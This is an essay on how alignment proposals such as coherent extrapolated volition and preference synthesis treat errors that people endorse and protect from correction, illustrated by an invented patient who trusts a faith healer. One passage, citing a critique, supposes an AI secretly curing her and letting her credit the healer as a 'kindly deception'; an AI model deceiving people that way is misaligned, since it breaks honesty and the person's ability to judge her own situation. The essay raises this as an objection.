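# How extrapolated volition, preference synthesis and moral parliaments treat errors that people endorse and protect from correction

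## What it is to endorse an error and forbid its correction

AI alignment studies how to make AI systems do what people want, and one of its old difficulties is that people's requests can rest on mistakes. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he guesses that it holds a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfill his request without helping him. Several proposals therefore set out a procedure that derives a person's values from facts about that person and corrects some of the person's mistakes in the process.

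Four of these proposals have different starting points. Coherent extrapolated volition starts from what people would wish if they knew more and thought faster. Preference synthesis weights and combines the preferences they have now. The moral parliament, which philosophers designed for anyone unsure what morality requires, starts from the moral theories a person finds plausible. June Ku's MetaEthical.AI starts from a person's own criteria for making decisions.

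Fred poses little difficulty for any of the four, since he would presumably thank anyone who told him about box B. Other people approve of a bias they have and want nobody to correct it. Ana, an invented patient, trusts a faith healer and discounts evidence against him. She thinks she is right to do so and that nobody should argue her out of it. But she also wants evidence to correct her medical judgement, though she judges by other standards in religion and family life. She now has an infection that antibiotics would cure, and she has gone to the healer instead of taking them. Whether he can clear an infection is a medical question, so her two wishes conflict here.

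### Preferences, biases and endorsements

A preference is a ranking of outcomes, or of ways of being, that a person holds more or less strongly. Ana, for example, prefers health to illness. Preferences are not the same as choices, because people who are less than fully rational will sometimes choose what they do not prefer. This point comes from the discussion under *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, a post that sketches an early form of preference synthesis.

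People also have preferences about which preferences or ways of thinking they should have. "I want to be more generous" is one such meta-preference. Meta-preferences can conflict with a person's other preferences, and Yudkowsky notes that we may want things we do not want to want.

Endorsement is a person's approval, on considering it, of one of their own preferences or tendencies. It is easily confused with having the preference. The discussion of *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* separates three attitudes to body weight: wanting to be thin, wanting to be fat, and wanting not to care. The first two are opposite preferences about weight. The third is disapproval of having any such preference, and a person who holds it may still want to be thin. Ana's case has the same two levels, since she trusts the healer and also approves of being a person who trusts him.

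A bias is a tendency that pulls judgement or choice away from a standard. Often nobody disputes the standard. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number that a person has just seen pulls their estimate of a price towards it, and hardly anyone thinks the estimate should depend on that number. Ana's discounting is harder to classify. It is plainly a bias by the standards of medical evidence, but by a standard of loyalty, a follower who dropped the healer at the first bad report would be the one in the wrong. The four proposals disagree partly because they differ on whose standard counts.

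### Three ways to approve of a bias

A father cheers loudest for his daughter's team, though he knows the other side plays better, and he likes being a father who does this. He approves of his own partiality, and his approval doesn't depend on a mistake. If he saw the league table, he would agree with it and keep cheering.

An approval can also rest on a false belief. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* describes a person who thinks that humans have souls and pigs do not, and who concludes that eating pork is fine and that liposuction defiles the human form. The post gives three likely outcomes if the person loses the belief about souls. They may decide that what matters is the capacity for thought and suffering, and stop eating pigs. They may decide that the idea of defilement makes no sense, and accept every kind of human enhancement. Or they may keep both verdicts and defend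 them as natural and traditional. The third outcome makes it hard to separate values from mistakes by supplying facts, because the person keeps the verdicts after losing their original justification. Perhaps the verdicts never depended on the belief about souls, or perhaps the person is now rationalising.

Ana also opposes the evidence and argument that could correct her trust in the healer, which makes her endorsement self-protective. (Psychologists have studied people who condone reasoning they recognise as biased, so the attitude is not far-fetched.) Either of the other kinds of approval can also be self-protective. Ana may falsely believe that the healer cures infections, and she may also cherish her loyalty to him for its own sake, as the father cherishes his. An observer can give the father and the pork-eater the missing fact and see whether their approval survives, but Ana forbids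 this test. The observer therefore cannot tell how much of her trust comes from attachment and how much from misinformation, and she may not know either.

Refusing to look at something is not in itself a sign of error. In *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, a post on how an agent's picture of itself can separate its biases from its values, a toy agent has to value an object and is prone to anchoring on a random number. Whenever the agent is aware of this effect, it acts in advance to stop its future self from seeing the number. The post sensibly concludes that the agent is opposing its own anchoring and that observers may class the anchoring as a bias. Ana also shuts out an input, but hers is the evidence about the healer, and shutting it out keeps the tendency going. An observer needs to know what a judgement is supposed to track before saying that the random number distorts it or that the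 evidence would correct it. The toy agent's picture of itself provides that answer, but Ana's provides two, since she wants her medical judgement to follow evidence and also wants her trust left alone.

### Why watching Ana does not settle it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) gives a mathematical argument that an observer cannot find out whether Ana's trust is a value or a mistake just by watching her, however long they watch. The paper treats behaviour as the result of a reward function R and a planner p, both hidden from the observer. R represents what the person wants by scoring each action in each situation between −1 and 1. The planner turns those rewards into actions, and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to infer R and p from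 it.

Suppose that R gives the healer a score of 1 and antibiotics a score of −1, and that p always picks the action with the highest score. Ana then goes to the healer, and on this account she is rational and values his care above the drug. Reversing the scores gives −R, which scores antibiotics 1 and the healer −1. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by the rule −p(R) = p(−R), so −p always picks the action with the lowest score. Then −p(−R) = p(R), and Ana again goes to the healer, but on this account she wants antibiotics and always acts against her own wishes. Both accounts give the same action in every situation she could be in, so further observation cannot separate them, even for an observer who already predicts her perfectly. But an AI that maximised R would leave her with the healer, and one that maximised −R would give her the drug. The theorem behind the example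 is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

Scientists often break ties between theories by preferring the simplest. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a plain-language account of the result, compares the situation with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. The angel theory is less simple, and the choice matters little anyway because both theories make the same predictions. The choice between explanations of someone's preferences matters much more, and simplicity does not help to make it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The reversed explanation needs little more than two extra minus signs, so it is about as short as the original. Some of the very shortest explanations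 are ones nobody would accept, such as that Ana wants exactly whatever she does, or that she wants nothing and merely acts. The explanation most people would find reasonable, which includes each human bias at its proper size, is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but call it a conjecture. Their results about the short explanations assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

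People rightly dismiss at once the idea that Ana always does the opposite of what she wants, but they do so using assumptions about how humans think that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They also describe a case with two believable explanations. Alice holds a full house at poker, which only an unlikely hand could beat, and she calls even though Bob has been betting with great confidence. She may want his money and trust the odds. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Similarly, Ana may want above all to be well and misjudge what the healer can do, or she may judge his powers accurately and want above all to stay loyal to him.

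Later work has not removed the difficulty. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that many reward functions fit the same behaviour even when the observer assumes that the agent plans optimally. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) restates the problem for agents of unknown rationality and proposes a practical workaround, which is to collect behaviour on tasks where the rewards are already known and learn from it how people's actions relate to their aims. This is reasonable for driving, where everyone agrees that hitting obstacles is bad. For Ana, somebody would first have to say whether loyalty to the healer is one of her rewards, which is the question in dispute.

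### Asking the person

If behaviour cannot separate biases from values, the person's own view of herself is an obvious place to look for the missing information. *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* proposes taking an agent's real reward to be the one that the agent models itself as having. This works well for anchoring, because almost everybody who learns about the effect disowns it. The method is also morally attractive, because an AI that corrects only what people themselves regard as errors is not imposing somebody else's idea of a good life on them.

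People's views of their own rationality are unstable, however. Armstrong and Mindermann point to evidence that the order of questions changes what people report about their own values. They also cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky of the Allais paradox, in which common choices between gambles break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. For most people, this instability is at least a reason to expect that more evidence and argument could improve their self-assessment, but Ana has ruled out both where the healer is concerned.

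A protected error is therefore hard for any proposal that relies on self-approval. If the procedure accepts Ana's judgement, it records a mistake about antibiotics as one of her values, and a powerful system might then act on that mistake indefinitely. A commenter on *A theory of human values* has a related worry about Armstrong's approach, which lets each person's meta-preferences determine their final preferences. The commenter would be less concerned if the subject were someone like the philosopher William MacAskill. If the procedure rejects Ana's judgement, it needs grounds for doing so, and an outsider's grounds could be badly wrong. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that people who try heroin behave as though they want it, so an AI might conclude that everybody wants heroin and that those who abstain are mistaken. Ana provides some grounds herself,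 because she wants evidence to correct her medical judgement. But she also forbids this correction, and nothing said so far explains why one of these meta-preferences should outrank the other.

An AI acting for Ana could honour her endorsement, leaving her trust alone and keeping contrary evidence from her. It could override the endorsement and act on what she would want without the error, which here probably means antibiotics. Or it could weigh the strength of her wish to protect that trust against her wishes to recover and to have evidence correct her. The proposals include little about errors that people protect, so what each would do with Ana is mostly an inference from its rules. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would go by what she and the rest of humanity would want if they knew more, thought faster and had more of the character they wish they had. It therefore leans towards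 overriding an error that would not survive those changes. Armstrong's preference synthesis, in the early form that *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* describes, would give her trust and her meta-preferences numerical weights and combine them. The moral parliament, as described in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021), would have delegates for the moral theories she finds plausible bargain and vote. Each theory would get delegates in proportion to her credence in it, so her trust would count only if one of those theories supported it. June Ku's MetaEthical.AI would look for the criteria by which Ana decides among her own preferences and use them to determine whether the prohibition stands.

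## How coherent extrapolated volition tests a protected error

Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even while he asks for box A. An AI couldn't observe a volition directly, so it would have to infer it from what it knows about the person, perhaps including a complete readout of their brain. Yudkowsky calls this procedure the dynamic. In the ideal case, its answer would match what you would say if someone put new knowledge into your mind, had you sit and think for a year, or asked you again after you had spent another fifty years growing up.

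He lists the changes in one sentence of eight clauses, which he calls poetic, and then explains each clause. The right-hand column below applies these changes to Ana, and everything in it is inference.

| Clause | Yudkowsky's explanation | What it could mean for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Knew more | Add the facts a person lacks, such as which box holds the diamond | She learns that the healer cannot clear infections |
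| Thought faster | Add time and thinking power, so that a person who planned to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes finds a simple one | She notices that her rule about medical evidence covers the healer too |
| Were more the people we wished we were | Make the changes of character that the person would make | She becomes more faithful, or more responsive to evidence, or both |
| Had grown up farther together | Model people developing in each other's company | She lives alongside other patients and other followers |
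| Converges rather than diverges | Leave options open where the future turns on decisions people have not yet made | The AI does not settle a question that she could decide either way |
| Cohere rather than interfere | Act on wishes that add up across people, judged by strength and clarity as well as number | Her wish is one among billions |
| Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated | Count only the desires and traits that the person would want counted | She may ask the AI to leave her doubts out |
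| Interpreted as we wish that interpreted | Let the procedure rewrite or replace itself | People may choose another way to handle cases like hers |

Yudkowsky also proposes three measures of how an extrapolation is going. Spread is the unpredictability of the result, as when somebody has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when somebody would not want a banana once they had it, but would complain indignantly if they didn't get it. Distance is the difficulty of explaining the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree after an explanation, at a medium distance they would need extended education and argument first, and at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible. Yudkowsky calls all three ad hoc and expects to replace them with more elegant principles. He gives no formulas, so applying them to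 Ana requires judgement.

### Serving what people were after

The strongest argument for the proposal starts from ordinary help. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on a reference site, describes a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you assume your friend would ask for it if they could see inside. If there is orange juice but it is poisonous, you don't bring it. In both cases you depart from the literal request to serve its purpose, and few people would say you were imposing your own values.

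Yudkowsky gives four reasons why handing Fred box A would not help him. Fred would be disappointed with A and happier with B. He would later wish he had chosen B. He wanted the diamond, and picked A only because he guessed it was there. He would have picked B if he had known where the diamond was. All four reasons favour box B, so Yudkowsky does not need to rank them.

When someone protects an error, an AI that relies on their later regret could reach a different answer from one that relies on what they would have chosen with better information. If Ana never finds out why her infection got worse, she may never wish that she had chosen differently, yet she might well have taken antibiotics if she had known the limits of what the healer could do. It is also uncertain whether she wanted better health or the healer's care.

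### The empty box

One sentence in the 2004 paper comes close to describing Ana. Fred adamantly refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong in this sort of case. Yet he would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition on this problem is muddled.

Fred's indignation at the empty box shows that he wanted the diamond all along, and that his insistence on box A works against his own purpose. The two refusals alone would also fit a man who wanted box A whatever it contained, but such a man would not complain that it was empty. The example implies a test, which is to predict how the person would react to the consequences of having their way, though Yudkowsky does not generalize it himself.

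Suppose that if Ana stayed with the healer and the infection spread, she would indignantly demand to know why nobody had stopped her. Her volition would then be muddled in the same way as Fred's, since she wants to recover but also wants to shut out the information that her recovery depends on. This diagnosis alone does not determine what the AI should do. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition muddled but does not add that Fred should get box B. That conclusion comes from the clause "knew more", because a Fred who knew where the diamond was would ask for box B, and an Ana who knew what the healer could do would presumably ask for the drug.

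Another Ana might accept the failure calmly, saying she knew he might not cure her and went because she belongs with him. Her wish contains no contradiction. She resembles the father who cheers for his daughter's team, and an AI following Yudkowsky's rules would have little reason to discount her trust, however biased it looked to a doctor. So the proposal can respect a bias, rather than treat it as an error, if the person would still stand by it after seeing the harm it did.

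Ana's calm is weaker evidence than it seems, because she might accept the failure by deciding that her faith was too weak or that the illness was a test. She would then be using the protected belief to explain the failure away, and her calm would show only that the belief was still protected. Fred could not explain his failure away, because an empty box is hard to reinterpret. To find out whether Ana's calm depends on the protected belief, the AI would have to predict how she would react if she understood why the infection had spread. But the test would then depend on giving her the knowledge she has refused. Her indignation would count only if she objected to having had her way, since she could be furious about being ill and still not regret her choice.

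Fred's refusal to discuss being wrong also matters. Ana, by contrast, has said that evidence should correct her medical judgement, which amounts to a standing instruction for cases where she is wrong about medicine. A third patient might say in advance, "If he can't cure me, leave me with him anyway." This answers the question that Fred evades and gives the AI a definite wish to respect. Yudkowsky's text does not discuss such instructions, but they would presumably reduce muddle, because the person has said which wish should give way.

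### A wish that Fred would repudiate

In Yudkowsky's other story about Fred, the wish rests on rationalisation rather than a simple mistake of fact. Fred decides to murder Steve, saying that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. Yudkowsky then supposes that an observer can look inside Fred's mind. Fred believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes to grow one day into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. But the history of his thinking shows that he wants to kill Steve out of hatred, and that protecting others is a rationalisation. If he hated less, Fred would repudiate the plan and be horrified that he had made it. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition, and notes that this is a medium-distance extrapolation.

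Fred's celestial beings are a myth of his culture, but his hope of being free from hatred would grow stronger even after he learned this, and Yudkowsky counts it as part of Fred's volition. An aspiration that began with a false belief can therefore be part of a person's volition if it remains after the belief is gone. The same reasoning might apply to some protected attachments. If Ana learned that the healer had no special powers and still wanted to be loyal to him, her loyalty would pass the same test.

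The story also shows that a person's stated justification is not decisive. In a milder example from Arbital, someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of goodness. They would change their mind if they saw a printout of their emotions, which would show a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes. Ana says she trusts the healer because he cures people, but an AI might find that she is mostly afraid of hospitals. If she also thinks fear is a bad reason to refuse treatment, her refusal fails by her own standard, as Fred's plan does.

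However, regret after a change of character is not enough to justify the change. The father would probably find his cheering silly if he loved his daughter less, but that doesn't mean his volition excludes the cheering. Fred's case is different because he already wants to stop hating. The clause about the people we wish we were therefore has to start from an existing wish. Ana has two such wishes, to be faithful to the healer and to let evidence govern her medical judgement. Strengthening both could make her conflict worse. Yudkowsky accepts that this can happen in general, and says that uncertainty about what kind of person to become can increase spread across hundreds or millions of other decisions.

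A commenter on Armstrong's *CEV* (2014), a post about the tension between coherence and extrapolation, suggests two checks for "self-protecting" desires such as heroin craving. The first is whether an earlier version of the person would have wanted the desire removed. The second is whether the person, with the desire gone and little else changed, would agree that this was an improvement. The second check has the same weakness as the father's case, since removing an attachment usually removes the reason to miss it. The first avoids this problem and works well for an addict who remembers life before heroin, but it would reveal little about Ana if she grew up among the healer's followers.

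### Whether facts or permission come first

The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" gives Ana's prohibition its best chance of surviving. Yudkowsky explains that a desire or trait counts towards a person's volition only if the person would want it to count. He adds that the dynamic determines whether Fred wants a desire included in his volition before it determines what kind of AI his volition wants. He does not say whether the answer comes from the present Fred or from one who already knows more.

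The outcome for Ana depends on the order of these steps. If "knew more" comes first, the AI models an Ana who knows that the healer cannot clear infections, then asks her which of her traits should count. She forbade argument about him at least partly because she thought the arguments were wrong, so without that belief she might drop the prohibition herself. If the AI starts by asking Ana as she is now, she can tell it to leave her view of the healer alone. The extrapolated Ana would then know more about everything except him, and the procedure would make her error permanent.

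Ana's veto depends on a broad reading of the clause. Yudkowsky's explanation mentions desires and aspects of personality, but not vetoing facts. On a narrow reading, Ana could ask the AI to ignore her flashes of doubt, or the curiosity that might lead her to look at the evidence, but the AI would still include the evidence in the extrapolation. The wording gives the broad reading some support, because it concerns how the whole extrapolation should run. Even on that reading, Ana would be giving two conflicting instructions, because she also wants evidence to correct her medical judgement. Putting permission first does not settle which instruction the AI should follow.

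A LessWrong post of May 2026, *many individual cevs are probably quite bad*, raises the same problem by imagining Hitler with godlike powers of knowledge and self-control. If he gains the knowledge first, he may realise that he blamed Jews for things that had other causes, and give up his antisemitism. If he gains the self-control first, he may notice that learning could change his values, and fix them so that nothing he learns later can change them. The post favours knowledge first but acknowledges that a mind prone to confirmation bias may not use new facts well, and that making it more rational is already a kind of self-modification. The same difficulty applies to Ana, who discounts evidence about the healer.

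Several replies try to resolve this problem. One commenter doubts that anybody would have reason to lock in a hatred they held only because of a mistaken theory, since a goal adopted as a means is not worth keeping when it stops working. This answer works well if Ana trusts the healer only as a means to health, but poorly if she has come to value the trust itself. Another commenter imagines religious people locking in their values so that they never abandon their faith, which is close to what Ana does. A third argues that learning and self-modification are the same process, and that a person who uses self-control to avoid knowledge has not been extrapolated at all. This reply fits the clause "knew more" well, but it gives that clause priority over the person's wishes about how to extrapolate them, which is the point in dispute.

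In a further reply, a commenter argues from the 2004 paper that order is harmless because the dynamic is meant to consider all possible branches. On this reading, a person whose outcome depends on the order has a wide spread, and the AI acts only on what the branches have in common. The reading is reasonable, since Yudkowsky does describe working the extrapolation out both ways and leaving options open where the results differ. The commenter concedes that the paper doesn't settle how to weight the branches. In Ana's case, the branches might share the conclusion that she should not die of the infection but differ on whether she should go on trusting the healer. The AI could then act to keep her alive and leave the question of her trust undecided.

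Yudkowsky addresses a version of the ordering problem in answering how the dynamic is supposed to recognise wisdom. He says the order of evaluation cannot be recursive, because you cannot ask which definition of a quality you would choose if you already had more of that quality. You can ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster. You can then ask that wiser self for a better definition, and repeat the question until the answers settle, while keeping track of the growing distance from the original person. The extrapolation has to start from the person as they are, rather than from an ideal self that nobody has yet defined.

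This removes the circularity, but Ana could still reach more than one stable outcome. If the first round gives her the facts about infections, she may end up trusting the healer with her soul and a doctor with her body. If the first round lets her protect her trust from correction, she may also reach a stable outcome, because no later Ana would ask the AI to remove the protection. A commenter on the 2026 post makes a similar point about acquired tastes. Someone who learns to like beer will be glad they did, and someone who never tries won't miss it, so both outcomes are stable and which one a person reaches depends on their history.

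Yudkowsky admits that something like this may be true of the whole procedure. Different satisfactory starting definitions of volition may lead to different final definitions, each the best by its own criterion, or they may all converge. He does not mind several endpoints as long as people end up somewhere good to live. He would also accept trying a second order of evaluation if the first produces no coherent answer, and giving up if the second fails too. But this rule would select an order because it produces agreement among people, which does not ensure that the order is right for someone who protects an error.

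The difficulty may come partly from picturing "knew more" as a conversation. In a reply to Armstrong's post, a commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, argues that the AI would load its own expectations into the person's decision-making, so that the modelled person anticipates what the AI anticipates, rather than tell a Christian fundamentalist that God does not exist and model them screaming at it. Ana's habit of dismissing critics would make no difference, because the modelled Ana hears no critic. She expects her fever to rise if she stays with the healer and to fall if she takes the drug. This is the most convincing answer to the worry that she would dismiss the evidence. It does not settle whether the AI may run the model against her wishes, and the same commenter remains unsure how to balance what people decide in words against their urges.

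### One volition among billions

Under coherent extrapolated volition, an AI acts on what humankind would want, so an extrapolation of Ana alone is only one input. Yudkowsky later explained that "coherent" means the AI "should only act on the coherent parts" of a person's or humanity's volition, which may not be coherent as a whole. Where people could go several ways, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not choose for them.

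The 2004 paper gives rough rules for combining people's wishes. Coherence increases as more people actively agree, and as they hold a wish with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It decreases as more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. A minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%. If most people shared Ana's kind of protected error and would be as indignant as Fred at the results, a clear-headed minority could outweigh them.

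A minority with a calm, stable bias could benefit from the same rule. People who have shielded a belief from doubt often hold it with great conviction, which can look like a settled philosophy. The rule applies to extrapolated wishes, so conviction that depends on ignorance should disappear before anyone counts it. But if the protection survives extrapolation, so does the conviction, which gives the wish more weight. The unresolved order of the clauses therefore matters more.

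Yudkowsky wants it to be easier to prevent things than to bring them about, so distance, muddle and spread weaken a "yes" faster than they weaken a "no". In his example, a far-future humanity is 80% likely to attach enormous value to cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand. This would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecake that exists. By the same rule, a future Ana's warning that she will regret dying of a curable infection should count for a lot even at some distance. A recommendation that she become sceptical of the healer would need far more certainty and agreement, so the proposal seems more likely to prevent her death than to change her mind.

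It might manage this without confronting her. Yudkowsky suggests that a world run on humanity's volition should have a small set of universal background rules, and should not optimise every detail of individual lives. He gives ageing and death as an example of a background rule he would like to change. An AI that made infections harmless to everyone would protect Ana from the consequences of her error without correcting it. Nobody would have to decide whether her trust was a value or a mistake. But this only works for errors whose harm the AI can remove without changing the person's mind. Making infections harmless would not help if Ana's trust damaged her relations with her children.

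Yudkowsky demoted these rules about coherence before the end of the paper, so none of them is firm. He explains that he had confused two purposes: a starting procedure for finding out what solution humanity wants, and what he calls a Nice Place to Live, a world in which people might stay. He decided that rules favouring compromise and caution make sense for the second, but that in the starting procedure they could make it too hard to replace a bad first attempt. He therefore reclassified the rules about coherence and influence as auxiliary ones, which might appear in the starting procedure only if they did not get in the way of better rules. He also provided for checking or abandoning the result. The change does not affect the empty-box passage, which is part of the explanation of "knew more", but it makes any precise claim about how much a muddled wish should count against other people's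 wishes less secure.

Arbital keeps the main idea but restates the changes to the person. The extrapolated person knows more, has considered more arguments, and has more self-knowledge and, to some degree, more self-control. The entry acknowledges that self-control raises questions about which parts of the self should control which others. Ana's case depends on one of these questions, which is whether her loyalty should control her respect for evidence or the reverse. One of the entry's examples favours respecting people's principles about their own desires. Giving a vegetarian pepperoni pizza because it would taste best to them would be unhelpful, however sure you were about the taste. Ana could claim the same respect for her loyalty, but it may depend on a mistake about medicine, whereas the vegetarian's principle does not depend on a mistake about pizza.

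Arbital suggests that the AI should leave alone matters on which people's volitions fail to cohere. Nearly everyone would want the AI to save them from being turned into paperclips, but people will go on disagreeing about pizza toppings. According to the entry, a small group that strongly opposes cruelty to animals should also prevail over a majority that gains little from it. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky points out a danger in giving determined minorities such power. If bargaining starts from a baseline in which a random person might become dictator, and 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, that 1% could extract huge concessions for not doing so. He credits the point to Thomas Cederborg and agrees that it rules out that baseline.

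### Whether extrapolation brings people closer

Yudkowsky expects extrapolation to reduce disagreement. People often disagree because they have guessed differently about facts, solved a problem badly, or have impulses they would rather not have. Knowing more, thinking faster and becoming more like the people they wish to be should remove some of those causes. Armstrong argues that extrapolation could have the opposite effect. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may behave much alike in everyday life, where any of them can be rude or kind. Their ideologies have more influence on how they vote and give to charity, and the most on how they would redesign the universe if they had complete power. Each one's paradise would almost always be hell for the others. Armstrong says that asking people to become more as they wish to be draws on those distant ideals, so coherence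 becomes harder the further one extrapolates.

Armstrong proposes to reverse the order, first combining what humanity wants now and then extrapolating the combination. This could make people's wishes easier to combine, but it could also make their protected errors harder to correct, a drawback he does not discuss. Many people would like others to leave their cherished beliefs alone, so a combination of present wishes might include a broad right to protect one's errors. The extrapolation would then start from a humanity that had already agreed to prohibit correcting them.

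The reply about loading the AI's expectations into the person is also meant to answer Armstrong. Someone who expects to live through a policy's consequences, as they would in a concrete situation, has less room for abstract ideology. That seems plausible for Ana, who would be imagining her own fever. It is less reassuring for ideals about how the world should be, because two people can foresee the same future accurately and still disagree about whether it is just. Neither side offers evidence beyond examples, and nobody has yet been able to test how far informed people would converge.

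In the 2026 LessWrong post *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, habryka defends the view that most people's extrapolated values would turn out well, including those of people we call evil. He argues that much of what looks like cruelty in a dictator comes from the demands of holding on to power and would stop once those demands ended. In the comments he extends the defence to false beliefs, arguing that people whose minds are intact would rarely prefer to keep a false belief with major implications for the future, because true beliefs are so useful and people know it. He makes an exception for those who have reorganised their whole way of judging evidence around one commitment. He wonders whether a survey could test his guess, and accepts that a stable preference for believing many false things would make his case harder to defend.

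If habryka is right, Ana will usually drop her prohibition once she understands what she loses by it. But a commenter on the post questions whether losing a belief is enough. A zealot who wants sinners in hell may have started from a belief about what God wants, but may now see their punishment as part of a just world. He could then keep the wish after he stops believing in God. Ana could similarly keep her trust after she stops believing all the medical claims that once supported it. The proposal would then have corrected her factual error but left an attachment that, as with the calm Ana, it has no clear reason to override.

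Two papers keep the idea of looking beyond people's present wishes but reject other parts of the proposal. *Positive Alignment* (2026), on AI that supports human flourishing, does not assume that flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. It aims at many actors pursuing different goals, and on that view there may be no final version of Ana whose verdict would settle her case. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI to people's aspirations rather than their flaws, objects that the proposal is "volitional all the way down". Its only standard of correctness is what people would want, so an AI that concluded idealised humanity endorsed some kindly deception would deceive.

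That objection shows, as the diamond case does not, that fully informed people might decide a sick woman is better off with a comforting illusion. The AI could then cure Ana's infection in secret and let her credit the healer, with the approval of extrapolated people who knew all the facts. *Position* would rule out this deception by making accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules minimum requirements, whatever else people want, on the grounds that almost any goal depends on them. It also argues that accuracy and competence are already implicit in "knew more" and "thought faster", and that people can check them today, whereas nobody can check an extrapolated volition. An AI that met these requirements could still leave Ana's trust in the healer alone, but it could not lie to her to preserve it.

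## How preference synthesis weighs a protected error

Preference synthesis combines Ana's present preferences, weighted by strength, into a single utility function that scores every outcome by how well it satisfies them. The inputs include her trust in the healer, her wish to protect that trust, and her wish for evidence to correct her medical judgement.

Stuart Armstrong set out the method twice. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018) gives formulas for how preferences raise or lower one another's weights. His 2019 research agenda has fewer formulas but explains more fully where the preferences come from. The two versions differ on what to do when a person's preferences are for or against one another, as Ana's are, and neither works through a case like hers.

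### Finding the preferences and their weights

In the 2019 agenda, Armstrong looks for preferences in people's mental models. He defines a partial preference as one that compares two situations in a person's mental model that differ in one respect. For example, someone going to the cinema imagines the evening with a friend and without one, and prefers the first, without considering the rest of the universe. "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)" is another partial preference. Ana has one if she imagines falling ill and would rather see the healer at her bedside than a doctor.

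Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot reveal what somebody wants, so Armstrong locates preferences in people's mental models. He acknowledges that nothing in nature compels this choice. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he defends it by pointing out that people who knowingly lie say something different from what they are modelling internally. An AI that could read Ana's models might see whether she pictures the healer curing her or only sitting with her. It would first have to work out which patterns in her brain stand for "healer" and "cure". Armstrong suggests testing which internal variables predict which things in the world, though reading those variables directly would take much better brain scanners.

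People use only a few mental models at any moment, so the AI also has to work out how a person would answer questions they have not yet considered. Armstrong limits the AI to one-step hypotheticals, which are short questions that move people only slightly from their present state of mind. He does this because questioning can create new preferences. "Imagine that you and your family are in space" is acceptable, but a long story that could sway the answer is not. The AI could ask Ana whether she would still want the healer beside her if a doctor had already cured her, but it could not give her a three-hour lecture on bacteria, even an accurate one, and then record what she wanted.

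This differs greatly from coherent extrapolated volition, which would add the missing facts however many there were. In a March 2019 post, Armstrong says that knowing more and thinking faster would put people in situations so unusual that the preferences they formed there are not directly relevant. He counts those preferences only if the person already wants to have the preferences this process would produce.

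Each partial preference receives a weight based on its strength. Armstrong would reduce the weight of preferences about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, because familiar concepts may break down there. The AI then groups similar preferences and extends them to rank all possible worlds on the point they concern. A fear of being mugged might become a general dislike of violence and theft. A commenter doubted that standard machine learning could do this for a preference such as valuing positive conscious experience, since nobody knows how to tell which physical systems have such experiences. Armstrong agreed that it can't yet do this, though he thinks the difficulty lies in the earlier step of working out what the person's concepts refer to.

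Finally, the AI puts the preferences on a common scale and adds them up according to their weights. Armstrong expects compromises to emerge from the sum, because few preferences are exact opposites. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could combine charity work with aggressive online games. If Ana did not regard seeing a doctor as a betrayal, a weighted sum would favour her taking the antibiotics and continuing to see the healer. Nobody would have to decide whether her trust in the healer was a value or a mistake.

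Meta-preferences enter the sum by raising or lowering the weights of other preferences, but they do not automatically override them. Armstrong says that a vague desire to meet some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. An earlier sketch, *Learning (meta-)preferences*, gave higher-order preferences precedence over all lower ones, though one of its own examples makes strict precedence look awkward. A diner takes the second-largest piece of cake to avoid seeming greedy. His choice depends on a piece he does not take, which breaks a rule of consistent choice that many people would endorse. Under strict precedence, he needs a still higher preference to keep his manners, whereas with weights he might keep them because he cares more about manners than about the rule.

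### Adequate rather than elegant

Armstrong thinks people have tried to systematise human values too elegantly. Some theories leave out most of what people care about, as hedonic utilitarianism does by counting only pleasure and pain. Other work examines a tiny part of the problem very thoroughly, such as the many papers on the trolley problem. He aims instead for an adequate result that meets two conditions. It must not lead to disaster by the person's current values, and a strong value or meta-value must strongly influence it unless the person's other values point strongly the other way.

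The best argument for this approach is that it preserves more of the person. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong compares it with reflective equilibrium, in which someone revises their preferences and meta-preferences until they all agree. He points out that very simple preferences reach this state easily, and that if many different minds would end up in a similar equilibrium, the process has discarded much of what made them different.

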